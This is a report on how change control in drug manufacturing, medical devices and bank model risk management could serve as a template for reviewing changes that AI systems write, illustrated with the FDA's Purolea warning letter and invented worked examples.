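# Change control in pharmaceuticals, medical devices and banking as a template for changes made by AI

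## What is change control, and why consider it for changes made by AI?

Change control is a formal system in which qualified people review a proposed change, the reasons for it and its possible effects, then approve or reject it. Drug makers, medical device makers and banks all use some form of it, because a small change to a tablet press, an insulin pump or a credit-scoring formula can hurt people who never learn of it. These industries built their systems for changes that people propose, but AI systems now also write software, procedures and designs, and someone still has to decide whether to accept them.

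Suppose a school kitchen wants to switch to a cheaper stock powder. The cook proposes the switch and gives the price as the reason. A colleague then looks for every dish that uses the powder and finds the soup, the rice and the gravy. The new brand contains wheat, so all three would become unsafe for a pupil with coeliac disease. The kitchen can drop the idea, or it can keep the old powder for that pupil's meals, reprint the allergen sheets and cook a trial batch before the manager approves the switch. A month later, somebody checks that the bill fell and that the right sheets are on the wall. If nobody had looked for the other dishes, the switch would have made the pupil ill, and it might have taken a while for anyone to connect the illness to the powder.

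### The steps

All three industries handle a change in the same order: proposal, rationale, impact assessment, evidence, approval, implementation and a check of the effect. Drug regulators have written this out most fully. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates both medicines and devices, adopted an internationally agreed guideline, *Q10 Pharmaceutical Quality System* (2009). It defines change management as a systematic way of proposing, evaluating, approving, implementing and reviewing changes. The best guide to what each step looks like on a factory site is a checklist for inspectors, *How to Evaluate and Demonstrate the Effectiveness of a Pharmaceutical Quality System* (2021), from PIC/S, a scheme through which national medicines inspectorates cooperate.

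A change proposal starts from a trigger, such as a new supplier, a fault in a batch or an updated regulation. Inspectors look for a written record of the trigger, the evidence for it, and the decision to accept or reject the proposal. The company must also be able to justify a rejection, especially when the change would have reduced a hazard, because the hazard remains.

The change rationale comes next. It records the purpose of the change, why the company chose this option and what evidence supports it. PIC/S asks companies to document the objectives, scope, expected outcomes and anticipated benefits. The expected outcomes matter more than they seem to, because someone can later check the result against them.

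The impact assessment is a documented search for everything else the change could affect. The European Commission's *Annex 15* (2015) is part of the EU guidelines on good manufacturing practice, the rules for making medicines consistently and to standard. Its search covers product quality, documentation, regulatory status, calibration, maintenance and "any other system". PIC/S adds other sites and other changes under way at the same time. Two changes that are harmless alone can do damage together, and the people proposing them are not well placed to notice.

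The company then gathers its evidence. Under Q10, a team of experts from areas such as development, manufacturing, quality and medical affairs judges it against criteria they set beforehand. If they chose the criteria after seeing the data, almost any result could pass. The European Commission also wants reviewers to look at the supporting data itself, not just a summary, before final approval.

The change goes live only after approval, and the file stays open afterwards. The company must confirm that the change achieved its purpose and, separately, that it did no unintended damage to the product. The European Commission's *Chapter 1 Pharmaceutical Quality System* (2012) requires both checks. The kitchen's new stock powder could easily have passed the first and failed the second.

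Device makers take their version of the sequence from ISO 13485, an international standard for quality management. Banks have the parts of it under other names. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) includes in good practice for a model a clear statement of purpose, testing, validation that generally comes before first use, and monitoring afterwards. It gives no step-by-step procedure for a change, so a bank has to assemble one from those passages. The bank's reviewers should provide "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed. Without standing, a reviewer could spot a flaw but not stop the release.

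### Verification, validation and the validated state

All of these rules use the terms verification and validation, which people outside the field tend to treat as synonyms. Verification means checking that a result meets its written specification, while validation means checking that a product, process or model does what its users need. A soup can pass verification because the cook followed the recipe to the gram, but fail validation because one pupil can't eat it. Software can likewise pass every test in its specification and fail validation because the specification left out a case that mattered.

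Validation means something somewhat different in each industry. In drug manufacture, process validation is documented evidence that a process, run within its established limits, reliably produces medicine that meets its specifications. Under the traditional approach, the European Commission generally accepts three consecutive batches, made under routine conditions, as a minimum. This mostly shows that the process is repeatable; clinical trials test whether the medicine helps patients. Validation in banking is broader. Validators assess whether a model performs as expected, compare its output with actual outcomes, and try to find where it stops being reliable.

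Under the drug rules, a process or system is in a "validated state" once somebody has shown that it works under known conditions and can produce the documents. That state applies only to one particular arrangement of materials, equipment, settings and software. If a factory changes the mixing speed, the old evidence describes a process that it no longer runs. In Annex 15, the Commission gives the purpose of change control as working out what action will keep the system in a validated state, and documenting it. This seldom means repeating the whole validation, and much of the skill lies in judging which of the old evidence still applies.

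A system can also lose this status without anyone making a decision. Small adjustments add up, so the Commission asks manufacturers to consider incremental changes over time and to keep monitoring the process. A bank's model can become outdated without being edited because customers or markets have changed, so the Federal Reserve treats monitoring as part of validation.

Both sets of guidance allow exceptions to this order in an emergency, with extra caution and someone responsible for the decision. A drug maker may start routine production before it finishes validation if the balance of benefit and risk for patients strongly favours it and authorised staff approve a documented justification. A bank with an urgent business need may use a model early, and should then consider controls such as limits on its use or closer monitoring.

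### Whom the rules bind

Anyone who holds a drug manufacturing authorisation in the EU must run a documented quality system. Directives create that duty, while *Chapter 1* and *Annex 15* are guidance on how to interpret them. Similarly, US federal regulations on good manufacturing practice bind manufacturers, while the FDA describes Q10 as recommendations that are not legally enforceable. National regulators inspect the factories. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs, those taking part in PIC/S include the FDA and authorities across Europe, Australia and Canada. The PIC/S checklist creates no new requirements either, but inspectors use it.

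**Medical device makers.** The Code of Federal Regulations' *Quality Management System Regulation* (2024) is law for manufacturers of finished devices sold in the United States, and it makes ISO 13485 compulsory by reference. Its design and development clause applies to the two higher-risk classes of device and to some low-risk ones, including any automated with software. If a manufacturer fails to comply, its device is legally "adulterated", and the FDA can act against both the device and the people responsible. The regulation took effect on 2 February 2026, when the older "design history file" was dropped from the rules. The FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026) explains that the agency switched to a new inspection process the same day.

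**Banks.** On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, issued joint guidance on managing model risk, replacing a 2011 letter known as SR 11-7. They expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It defines models as complex quantitative methods that use statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. Each regulator supervises its own set of banks, but the guidance is advisory. The OCC told bank chief executives in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that non-compliance would not lead to supervisory criticism. Regulators can still act when poor management of models leads to a breach of law or an unsafe practice.

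The three differ considerably in how binding they are. The device regulation imposes a duty backed by penalties. The bank guidance only describes sound practice, so anyone who borrows from it has to find another reason for people to follow it when they are busy.

### AI as the thing changed and AI as the author

People who ask how change control applies to AI often have one of two different situations in mind. In the first, the AI system is the thing being changed. For example, a bank retrains the machine-learning model that scores its loan applicants and has to show that the new version is sound. This raises questions about how a statistical system behaves on new data. In the second, an AI system makes the change. For example, a coding agent rewrites the ordinary program that calculates interest on savings accounts, and the finished program contains no AI. The difficulty here is knowing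 why the code looks the way it does, and whether anyone at the bank could explain it.

This report is mainly about changes made by AI. It covers the rules for changing AI systems where they are instructive, and those rules sometimes apply directly, because an AI can change an AI system. For example, the coding agent might rewrite the loan model itself. The bank regulators excluded generative AI (systems that produce text, code or images) and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) from the 2026 guidance, on the ground that both are new and changing fast, but the guidance still covers other AI models. It defines a model by what it does, regardless of who wrote it, so on a plain reading it covers the rewritten loan model but not the agent that rewrote it. The regulators leave banks to decide on suitable controls for such tools, and the OCC says that the agencies plan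 to ask for information on how banks use generative and agentic AI.

The drug rules also apply regardless of who proposes a change. The Commission's definition of change control requires the people who review a change to be qualified and to come from the appropriate disciplines, but it sets no such requirement for whoever proposes it. That may be why the FDA needed no new rule for its first clear case of an AI author.

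The case concerned Purolea Cosmetics Lab, whose plant in Livonia the FDA inspected in October 2025. The FDA sent the company a warning letter on 2 April 2026, with a section on inappropriate use of AI, as the trade magazine Manufacturing Chemist reported. Purolea had used AI agents to write its product specifications, operating procedures and master production records, which tell staff how to make each batch. Its quality unit, the department that approves such documents, had not adequately reviewed them. The company had also skipped process validation. When investigators asked why, staff replied that the AI agent had never told them it was required, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s first AI-focused cGMP warning letter signals new scrutiny for manufacturers*. Purolea has since stopped making drugs.

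Purolea is an extreme case, and lawyers largely agree about the outcome. James Boiani, an FDA regulatory attorney, told BioSpace that he considered it a traditional enforcement action in which AI happened to be heavily involved. The case is a good example of a failure in which the documents may have looked complete, but something was missing and nobody at the company knew enough to notice.

More capable companies could run into a milder form of the same problem. AI systems already write much of the code at some software companies, and the person who approves it may only partly understand it. When a human author's explanation is thin, the reviewer can ask which alternatives failed and which part felt risky. With an AI author, there may be nobody to ask, or the AI may answer fluently whether or not its answer describes how the change came about. The written record then has to include what a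 human author would have remembered.

The FDA's position so far, stated in the Purolea letter, is that an authorised member of the quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent". The National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) raises the question of how much review is enough. Companies would gain something from using a tool if they could check its work less as it proved reliable. Without a standard that allows this, quality staff who could be held responsible for violations have little incentive to check less, and much of the saved time goes back into checking. The FDA's requirement settles who is responsible but doesn't help the reviewer tell a good document from one that is merely plausible.

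A template for AI-made changes would have to supply that help by making the reason for a change checkable by someone who did not write it. Suppose an AI system proposes to shorten the time a hospital pharmacy's ordering program waits for a reply from the stock database. "Improves responsiveness" gives the approver nothing to check. A more useful reason would be that the ordering screen froze on busy mornings while the program waited, and that a five-second limit prevents this in testing. It would also include the fact that one other program, the nightly stock count, shares the setting and keeps the old value because it needs longer. A reviewer can compare the freezes with the logs, rerun the test and search for other programs that use the setting. If the search finds a third program, the reviewer has caught the mistake before it reached the pharmacy, without needing to know how the AI system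 arrived at its proposal.

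## What must a drug manufacturer show before it changes a process?

A drug manufacturer in the EU must show that it has looked for the effects of a proposed change, planned any new testing those effects require, and given the results to the people who approve the change. Section 11 of the European Commission's Annex 15 sets out these requirements in seven short clauses. The US clause on changes focuses on who must approve them. Neither text describes a good record in much detail, but the PIC/S checklist does.

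### The European rule, clause by clause

In clause 11.1, the Commission puts change control in the company's quality system and treats it as part of knowledge management, its term for a systematic way to acquire, analyse, store and share information. This implies that the change record should help both the person signing it now and whoever runs the process years later.

Under the Commission's clause 11.2, a company needs written procedures for handling a change before anyone proposes one. They must cover changes to starting materials, product components, processes, equipment, premises, the product range, methods of production and testing, and batch size, as well as any other change that may affect quality or reproducibility. Clause 11.3 deals with changes to a design space, a range of settings that the regulator has approved in advance.

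Clause 11.4 contains the impact assessment, which is meant to avoid unintended consequences and to plan any validation, verification or requalification (showing again that equipment works as it should) that the change needs. The assessment should therefore end in a list of tests, or a reason why none are necessary. It also covers regulatory status. The authorities approved the medicine with a particular process in mind, and the company may have to apply to them before it changes that process.

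Under 11.5, "responsible persons or relevant functional personnel" must approve the change, and the company's own quality system determines who they are. Under 11.6, the review of supporting data must confirm that the company has demonstrated the impact of the change, so a prediction is not enough at this stage. This implies at least two decisions for a change that needs trial batches, because someone has to permit the trial before there is any data to review.

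After a change is made, clause 11.7 calls for a check that it succeeded, but only "where appropriate". PIC/S left out those two words when it quoted the clause in its checklist, which may indicate how inspectors read it.

None of the seven clauses tells a company to write down why it wants the change. The last one implies that the company has done so, since nobody can confirm that a change succeeded without knowing its purpose. PIC/S explicitly asks for this record.

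Annex 15 is only guidance, but for animal medicines, manufacturing requirements that used to appear in guidance as "should" have been directly applicable EU law with "shall" since 16 July 2026, according to Mondaq's *A New Regulatory Landscape For Veterinary Manufacturers*.

### The revision of Annex 15

The 2015 text will remain in force for some time while the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which coordinates medicines regulation in the EU, revises it with PIC/S. EMA's *Concept paper on the revision of the guidelines on Good Manufacturing Practice* (2026) explains why. Annex 15 is optional for companies that make active substances, the ingredients that give a medicine its effect. In 2018, regulators found nitrosamine impurities in sartans, a group of blood pressure medicines, and a later review traced them partly to manufacturers who knew too little about their own processes. That review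 recommended making the annex mandatory for makers of active substances. The revision will do this and bring the annex into line with newer guidance on risk.

EMA first planned to publish the final text by December 2026. After the public consultation on the concept paper, it moved the draft to December 2026, with comments until March 2027 and publication of the final text in April 2028. A transition period of at least six months should follow, according to *Corrigendum*, a trade news item about the new dates.

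The concept paper proposes no new change control requirements for makers of finished medicines, although the drafting group may add topics. A comprehensive review of the annex will begin only after the current revision ends. PIC/S has replaced its 2007 recommendations on qualification and validation. *PIC/S updates guideline on process qualification and validation studies* (Eglovitch, 2026) reported that the new version would take effect on 1 October 2026. According to GMP Publishing's *PIC/S revised recommendations on qualification and validation*, some of the new version's content goes beyond the current annex and may indicate where the revision is heading.

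### The American rule

Section 211.100 of Title 21 of the US Code of Federal Regulations requires drug manufacturers to have written procedures for production and process control. The relevant departments must draft, review and approve these procedures, "including any changes", and the quality control unit must then review and approve them. Staff must follow the procedures, document their work as they do it, and record and justify any deviation.

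The quality control unit is the department that failed to review the AI-written documents at Purolea. The eCFR's *Responsibilities of quality control unit* gives it the power to approve or reject ingredients, packaging, part-finished materials and finished drugs, along with any procedure or specification that affects a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. The eCFR's *Production record review* also requires it to approve the production records before a batch leaves the factory.

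Section 211.100 is stricter than Annex 15 in that it has no exception for minor changes and specifies which department must approve them. But it doesn't require manufacturers to look for a change's side effects or check the result afterwards. Q10 covers both, but the FDA can't enforce it. A plant could therefore satisfy the wording of 211.100 with a properly signed change that nobody had thought hard about. Other sections require manufacturers to test samples from each batch and, where appropriate, to check properties such as tablet weight and how fast the drug dissolves. These tests would probably catch some of the damage.

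### How much work a change deserves

EUPATI's training page *Pharmaceutical Quality System (PQS)* reproduces Q10's two aims for change management. A company should make improvements "in a timely and effective manner" and have a high degree of assurance that a change has no unintended consequences. These aims conflict, because a factory that investigates every change exhaustively will delay improvements, including some that would make its medicines safer.

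A companion guideline, Q9(R1), deals with this by matching the formality of the work to the risk. The International Council for Harmonisation, through which regulators and drug companies agree on common guidelines, wrote both. The FDA issued the revised version in May 2023, and it came into effect in the EU on 26 July (EMA, *ICH guideline Q9 (R1) on quality risk management*, 2023). FDA's *Q9(R1) Quality Risk Management* (2023) gives poor understanding of what "formality" means as one reason for the revision.

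The formality required depends on how important, uncertain and complex the matter is. It can range from a short justification written by a competent person to a team using a recognised method and documenting each step. The more important the decision, the more formality it needs and the harder the company should work to reduce uncertainty, according to a passage quoted in RAPS's *ICH releases revised Q9 guideline to improve risk*. Handling small matters informally frees people for the difficult ones, but the guideline does not accept a lack of resources as a reason for less formality, as Outsourced Pharma (2023) pointed out.

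PIC/S applies the same idea to individual changes. Companies often class each change as critical, major or minor. For a simple, low-risk change, the impact assessment is enough. A complex or significant change needs a formal risk assessment, which is a more thorough analysis of what could go wrong.

### A new supplier: the proposal

Inspectors needed a checklist partly because another international guideline, Q12, would let a company with an effective quality system manage more of the evidence for a change internally. Pink Sheet, a trade publication, explained that inspectors would therefore have to judge whether the system is effective. The PIC/S checklist covers four stages: the proposal, the risk assessment, planning and implementation, and the review of effectiveness. An invented example shows what each stage would require.

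Suppose a company makes an epilepsy tablet. The mix contains a little magnesium stearate, a waxy powder that stops tablets from sticking to the press. The supplier plans to stop making the powder in nine months, so the company wants to buy it elsewhere. The new powder is just as pure, but its finer particles coat the other ingredients more thoroughly, so water gets in more slowly and the tablet may release its drug too late.

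A good proposal would attach the supplier's letter and give the amount of powder in stock, the company's reasons for preferring this supplier to the others it considered, and the names of the two other tablets that contain the powder. It would also say that the company expects production to continue without a gap and the tablets to dissolve as they did before. One of the other tablets belongs to a different company, which pays the factory to make it. PIC/S includes such customers among the people who may need to take part, so the proposal should name a contact at that company.

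"Alternative source needed for business continuity" would be an inadequate entry. Even if it's true, a reviewer can't check it against anything, and nobody could use it a year later to decide whether the change had worked.

The proposal must also cover other changes under way. In this factory, engineers have proposed mixing the powder for longer, because some tablets in recent batches contained slightly too much drug and others slightly too little. Longer mixing also spreads the waxy coating more thoroughly. The two proposals come from different departments, and each looks reasonable when read alone. An entry of "none" under "other changes in progress" is useful only if somebody has searched the list of open proposals, so a good entry gives the date of the search and what it found.

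### The risk assessment

The company should class this change as major because the medicine is important, the company has no experience with the new powder, and three products depend on it. PIC/S wants the assessment to use current knowledge of the product and the process, and to document existing and needed controls. It also says that, at a minimum, a change should maintain product quality or patient safety and should not make the process more variable.

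A useful entry would list slower release of the drug as the main hazard. The existing control is a dissolution test, which measures how much drug a tablet releases in a set time. The missing control is a limit on the particle size of incoming powder. The entry should also state that nobody yet knows how the new powder behaves with longer mixing.

Meeting the same specification doesn't show that the change has no impact, because the specification covers purity but not particle size. The new powder would meet it and could still make the tablet dissolve more slowly. According to the eCFR, US manufacturers may rely on a supplier's report of analysis provided they do at least one specific identity test themselves and periodically confirm that the supplier's results are reliable. But even a reliable report wouldn't help here if it has no figure for particle size.

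The Commission also says a company should qualify the suppliers of critical ingredients before it makes validation batches, or document a risk-based justification for doing otherwise.

### Planning, and criteria fixed in advance

PIC/S asks companies to decide before implementation what data they need and what results will count as acceptable. A criterion such as "dissolution results to be satisfactory" would be inadequate, because someone could decide later what "satisfactory" means.

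In the example, the company sets two criteria. Every tablet tested must release at least 80% of its drug within 30 minutes, and the process must have a capability index of at least 1. The index is one of the statistics that PIC/S suggests for judging how well a company controls a risk. It compares the distance between the average result and the limit with the spread of the results. When only a lower limit matters, the formula is:

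Capability index = (average − lower limit) ÷ (3 × standard deviation)

The company makes small trial batches with each combination of powder and mixing time, and tests 36 tablets from each combination. Every tablet passes, and the invented results look like this:

| Powder | Mixing time | Average released | Standard deviation | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Usual | 92% | 3 points | 1.33 |
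| New | Usual | 91% | 3 points | 1.22 |
| Old | Longer | 91% | 3 points | 1.22 |
| New | Longer | 90% | 4 points | 0.83 |

Either change alone is acceptable, but the two together fail the second criterion. If the results follow a normal distribution, about one tablet in 160 would fall short with both changes, compared with about one in 30,000 before. A sample of 36 tablets would contain none that fall short roughly four times out of five.

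The production manager might now point out that every tablet passed and suggest dropping the index. If the company had never written the criterion down, that argument would probably succeed. Because it did, the Commission's Annex 15 requires it to record the failed result as a deviation, investigate it fully, and give a scientific justification for any later change to the criteria. Similarly, the annex does not accept washing and retesting equipment until the residue results are acceptable.

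The plan also has to cover the period before the change. PIC/S asks what risks the company runs in the meantime and what temporary measures it needs. Here, the company could buy several months' extra powder from the old supplier and check that it won't expire before use. The record should also contain the approval to go ahead and any updates that the authorities need.

### What happens to the rejected proposal

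The company decides to change supplier and keep the usual mixing time, so it rejects the engineers' proposal. It has to justify the rejection in the record, because the uneven amount of drug that the engineers wanted to fix remains.

A good entry would give the trial result, explain that longer mixing is unsuitable with the finer powder, and say what the company will do about the uneven tablets, such as taking extra samples from each batch while it looks for another remedy. It should also note that longer mixing was acceptable with the old powder, so that someone can reopen the proposal without repeating the whole trial if the company changes supplier again. If the entry said only "Not taken forward", a new engineer could propose longer mixing again in two years with no way of knowing about the problem.

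### The review afterwards

The company now makes full-size validation batches with the new powder, reviews the data and gives final approval. Before the file closes, a reviewer compares the results with the original objectives and criteria. The reviewer should be able to show with figures that production continued without a gap and that the tablets still dissolve fast enough.

PIC/S also asks companies to assess the risks that remain and to monitor any unintended consequences for a period fixed in advance. They should then update their risk assessments and written procedures with what they learned. In the example, the new limit on particle size has to go into the powder's specification. Otherwise, the purchasing department could buy an even finer powder next year without breaking any rule.

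A passing first batch and no complaints are not enough to close a change. The manufacturer can't tell from one delivery of powder how much the supplier's product varies between deliveries, and patients are unlikely to trace a bad week to a tablet that dissolved slowly. Monitoring should continue long enough to cover tablets made from several deliveries.

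## What must a medical device maker record when a design changes?

A company that sells medical devices in the United States must record each design change, its review of the change and any action it found necessary. It must approve the change before carrying it out. These duties came from the FDA's own wording until 2 February 2026 and now come from ISO 13485. Neither the old rule on design changes nor the ISO clause that replaced it expressly requires the company to record its reasons for the change or for the old design.

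### From user needs to production

Drug makers apply Annex 15 mainly to manufacturing, but the device rules also cover design. Congress gave the FDA power over device design in 1990, after findings that faulty design had caused a significant proportion of recalls, according to *Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024). The FDA then introduced design controls, a series of checks that connect users' needs to what the factory produces.

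Design inputs turn a user need into requirements that can be tested. For a catheter, a thin tube that doctors insert into the body, the user need is a tube that survives bending. "Must withstand repeated flexing" is too vague, according to the FDA's *Design Control Guidance for Medical Device Manufacturers* (1997). The agency prefers a requirement that the catheter show no cracks after being coiled to a diameter of 50 mm and straightened fifty times. Design outputs are the products of the design work, such as drawings, material specifications and assembly instructions.

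The team verifies the design by running the coiling test. At a design review, people from the relevant departments examine the results and decide whether the project is ready to continue. For validation, the maker takes catheters made by the factory's normal methods and tests them in real or simulated use, where doctors may bend them more sharply than the engineers assumed. The team then transfers the design to production by turning it into instructions that the factory can follow reliably.

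The output of each design stage becomes the input for the next, so a change at one stage can undermine all the later ones. In real projects, stages overlap and are revisited, and the FDA accepts that this linear sequence suits only some simpler devices.

### Late changes and forgotten reasons

Most design changes happen early, before the maker has done much validation, and the FDA considers a simple inspection enough for most of them. The later a change comes, the more important it is to revalidate the design. The agency knew of "numerous cases" in which late changes that looked harmless had disastrous consequences.

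In one of them, a valve in a ventilator kept sticking because of moisture in the breathing circuit. The manufacturer solved the problem by making the valve's disc slightly heavier, and did little testing because the change was minor. When the new valves went into production, many failed because the heavier disc had more inertia and made the cage around it come apart. These failures were more dangerous than the sticking and led to a safety recall.

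The FDA says a maker should want a design history because contracts expire, companies reorganise and engineers move to other jobs. Even a designer who stays may forget the reason for a decision within weeks. The FDA makes this point separately from its account of the ventilator, which doesn't mention anyone forgetting anything.

These two problems can easily combine. Suppose the ventilator's first designer had chosen a light disc to protect the cage, then left the company. The engineers fixing the sticking valve would have found the disc's weight on a drawing, but no warning against increasing it.

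Another of the FDA's cases involved a pump that delivered liquid food to patients and had begun to behave erratically. Some symptoms suggested a software problem, but the manufacturer had no copy of the source code, the version that programmers read and edit. A contractor had written the program, supplied it on a chip and left after a dispute. The company could copy the chip for every pump, but it had no practical way to maintain the program. Partly for this reason, the pump was subject to a mandatory recall, and all known units were destroyed. A company that accepts working code from an AI system without understanding it would at least have the source code, but it could have similar trouble maintaining the program when something goes wrong.

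### The rule until February 2026

The former rule on design changes, section 820.30(i) of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (*Design Controls*, 1999), required a maker to have procedures for identifying, documenting, reviewing and approving design changes before implementing them. The procedures also had to cover "validation or where appropriate verification". Read literally, this made validation the norm and allowed verification to replace it in suitable cases.

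Section 820.30(j) required a design history file for each type of device. The file had to contain or reference the records needed to show that the maker had followed its approved design plan and the regulation. The FDA accepted that these records might be spread across engineers' notebooks, emails and several departments, as long as the manufacturer could retrieve them when needed.

### The rule since February 2026

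Section 820.30 of the Code of Federal Regulations is now empty. Section 820.10(c) instead requires device makers to comply with clause 7.3 of ISO 13485. Alan Golden's *Change Impact Assessments* (2019) quotes clause 7.3.9, the part on design changes.

Under this clause, the maker must determine how significant a change is for the device's function, performance, usability, safety, intended use and regulatory requirements. The regulatory part includes asking whether the changed device needs a new FDA submission or whether a predetermined change control plan already covers the change. Before implementing the change, the maker must review, verify and approve it, and validate it "as appropriate".

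The review must consider how the change affects the device's parts, risk management, manufacturing processes, and devices still in production or already delivered. For example, a new battery connector might work in new monitors but leave hospitals unable to buy batteries for their old ones. The old rule did not list these effects, so a maker could more easily have approved the connector without considering the old monitors.

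The testing requirements also differ. Every change now needs verification, and validation is required "as appropriate". ISO explains in its 2017 handbook on the standard that a requirement marked "as appropriate" applies unless the organisation can justify otherwise, so a maker that skips validation must be able to defend that decision.

The design and development file under clause 7.3.10 of ISO 13485 replaces the design history file. The FDA says it must contain or reference all the records needed to show that the maker met the design requirements, including the design plan and procedures. The agency dropped the old name because the standard does not use it, and it considers the old and new record-keeping requirements similar in substance.

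The point at which makers must start recording has not changed much either. They must document changes made after they approve the initial design inputs, and any changes that correct a design fault after release to production. The FDA does not expect them to keep every idea from the very early stages. Where ISO 13485 calls for approval, the FDA takes this to mean a signature and a date.

The FDA confirmed that the new text no longer explicitly requires an independent reviewer. Under the old rule, each design review had to include somebody without direct responsibility for the stage under review, because people close to a design may overlook its errors. ISO 13485 calls for representatives of the functions concerned and other specialists, which the agency said gives companies flexibility over whom to include. Anyone who copied the 2026 rules for AI-made changes would have to add the independent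 reviewer back, and I expect that reviewer to matter more when nobody at the review wrote the design.

### What inspectors now look at

Mullen and Baumhardt (2026) explain in *Understanding FDA's Risk-Based Inspection Model Under QMSR* that FDA investigators used to organise their work around four areas: management, corrective action, design controls, and production. There are now six, including change control. Investigators start with the maker's risk management file and use the risks in it to decide what to examine. In a routine follow-up inspection, they look at at least one element in each area. Mullen and Baumhardt list only one element under change control, product and process changes, so it seems that most inspections will now include a review of some changes.

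FDA investigators may also read records from before February 2026, and they can now see internal audits, supplier audits and management reviews, which the old regulation did not let them see. Several commenters had told the agency that the old exception helped keep these reports complete and useful. The FDA replied that other regulators already had access to them. Mullen and Baumhardt think it remains to be seen whether companies will now put less detail in their audits. Engineers could also become less willing to write down doubts in a change record, since an inspector may read them.

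### Does the file preserve reasons?

The file reliably records results, but it records the reasons for design choices only in places. Under the old rule, the record of a design review had to include the results, the design, the date and the reviewers' names. Verification and validation records also had to include the methods. A maker could meet these requirements without explaining any of its design choices.

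Some of the records could be even less detailed, because the FDA allowed makers to document certain verification work through their sign-off procedures. A signature on a drawing then meant that someone had checked it. A later engineer could learn from the signature who had approved the disc's weight, but not what that person had compared it with. A traceability matrix, which links each requirement to the design element that meets it and the test that shows this, would help more, but it wouldn't show why the designer chose that element over another.

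The current rules do force a maker to give reasons in a few places:

| Entry | What the maker must record or be able to show | Does it force a reason? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of a change | Signature and date | No |
| Record of a change under clause 7.3.9 | The change, its review and any necessary actions | Not expressly |
| Decision not to validate a change | A justification | Yes |
| Number of devices tested | A rationale for the sample size | Yes |
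| Decision not to investigate a complaint | The reason, or a similar earlier investigation | Yes |

The entry on sample sizes comes from RAPS's *Setting up a Quality Management System*, which lists the rationale for sample sizes among the design matters that an ISO 13485 system covers. The last entry is relevant because user complaints often lead to design changes. In all three entries that require a reason, the maker explains why it did not do more work. A maker that tests a change thoroughly may never have to explain why it wanted the change.

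Risk management records are probably the best place to find the reason for an old decision. If the ventilator's designer had recorded the light disc as a protection against damage to the cage, the engineers reviewing the heavier disc under clause 7.3.9 would have had to consider that record. But these records would include only reasons that somebody recognised as related to safety. A designer who chose a part because it was cheap or easy to assemble might not record the reason, even if a later change depended on it.

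Many companies fill the gap with their own forms. Golden recommends separate entries for the change, the reason and the justification. The reason is why the company wants the change, and the justification is why the change is acceptable, given its effects on everything else. He says the most common mistake in the justification is to repeat the reason. On his form, the team answers questions about possible effects and must support any answer of "no impact" with evidence or argument. He exempts only a short list of changes, such as spelling corrections that don't affect the meaning. Adding a second supplier of a supposedly identical part still needs the full assessment, because the company has to prove the part is identical.

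The ventilator case shows why the reason for a change and its justification should be separate entries. The manufacturer had a good reason for the heavier disc, since the old one was sticking, but it had no justification, which would have required finding out what the extra weight did to the cage. An AI system could likewise give a true and convincing reason for a change that breaks something else, and this would be easy to miss on a form with one box for both.

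Dates help reviewers judge whether a justification rests on evidence. Devine, another device consultant, quotes findings against a maker of drug-screening tests that wanted to extend a product's shelf life. The company's stability study was dated 9 May 2008, more than six weeks before the earliest of its raw data, which were dated 24 June 2008 and 12 February 2009. Because the company had dated both records, a reviewer could see the problem without understanding the chemistry.

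## What must a bank show when it changes a model?

US bank regulators no longer spell out what a bank should show when it changes a model. Under SR 11-7, the guidance in force until 17 April 2026, they expected a bank to document the evidence for its choices, compare them with alternatives, and validate any material change before using the new version. SR 26-2, which replaced it, keeps most of the principles but few of the details, so anyone designing a record for AI-made changes will probably find more to borrow from SR 11-7.

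### What regulators asked for in 2011

The OCC and the Federal Reserve issued the guidance together, and the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) is the covering letter. In 2017 the FDIC adopted the guidance for the banks it supervises, and its *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* contains the full text with small technical changes.

Most of the text is about building models, but its demands also make sense when a bank rebuilds part of one. Suppose a bank uses a model to estimate how likely car-loan applicants are to default. Losses have been higher than the model forecast, so a developer proposes replacing one input, years in the current job, with a measure of how much an applicant's income varies from month to month.

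The regulators wanted documented evidence for "all model choices", including the theory, assumptions, data and calculations. The developer would have to explain why irregular income should predict default and show that the data suit the purpose. If the bank can see monthly income only for its existing account holders, the developer should record that limitation, because other applicants may behave differently.

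The bank regulators also called comparison with alternative approaches a fundamental part of sound modelling. A good record would therefore show what happened when the developer kept the old input but gave it a different weight. In this respect they asked for more than Annex 15 or the ISO clause on design changes.

The 2011 text also contains a small version of the impact assessment, in which developers were to evaluate how a model's results affect other models that use them as inputs. In the example, the bank might feed the car-loan estimates into a second model that calculates how much money to set aside for losses. Staff could use the bank's inventory, a list of all its models, to find such links. The regulators thought it useful for the inventory to show where each model's inputs come from.

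Any redevelopment of a model, or material change in its structure or technique, needed validation before the bank implemented it. Smaller adjustments needed independent review. The regulators gave no threshold for "material", so each bank had to decide whether a change such as replacing one input counted.

The regulators used the term "change control" for the computer code behind a model. Only approved people should be able to alter the code, and the bank should log every change so that auditors can examine it. The log shows who changed a line and when, but not why, so the reasons have to be in the documentation.

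Under the FDIC text, that documentation should let someone unfamiliar with the model understand how it works, what its limits are and which assumptions matter most. The regulators recognised that developers who know a model well may not see the point of writing this down, and told banks to give them incentives to do it. They seem to have had later readers in mind, such as new staff or examiners. When an AI system writes the change, the person approving it may be the first reader who is unfamiliar with the model.

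### Effective challenge

In 2011 the regulators made effective challenge the guiding principle of the whole text. It depended on three conditions:

- **Incentives.** Reviewers have more reason to object when they work separately from the developers, and when pay and company culture reward criticism. A reviewer whose bonus depends on getting models into use quickly has a reason to approve them.
- **Competence.** Reviewers need the technical skill to follow the model and enough knowledge of the business to see where it could go wrong.
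- **Influence.** Reviewers need explicit authority, standing in the bank and support from senior managers.

The regulators also suggested a practical sign that reviewers have influence, which is a pattern of cases where validation led the bank to change a model or its use. An examiner could look for such cases in the bank's files. If reviewers have approved 200 changes without altering any of them, either the developers are very good or the reviewers have little influence.

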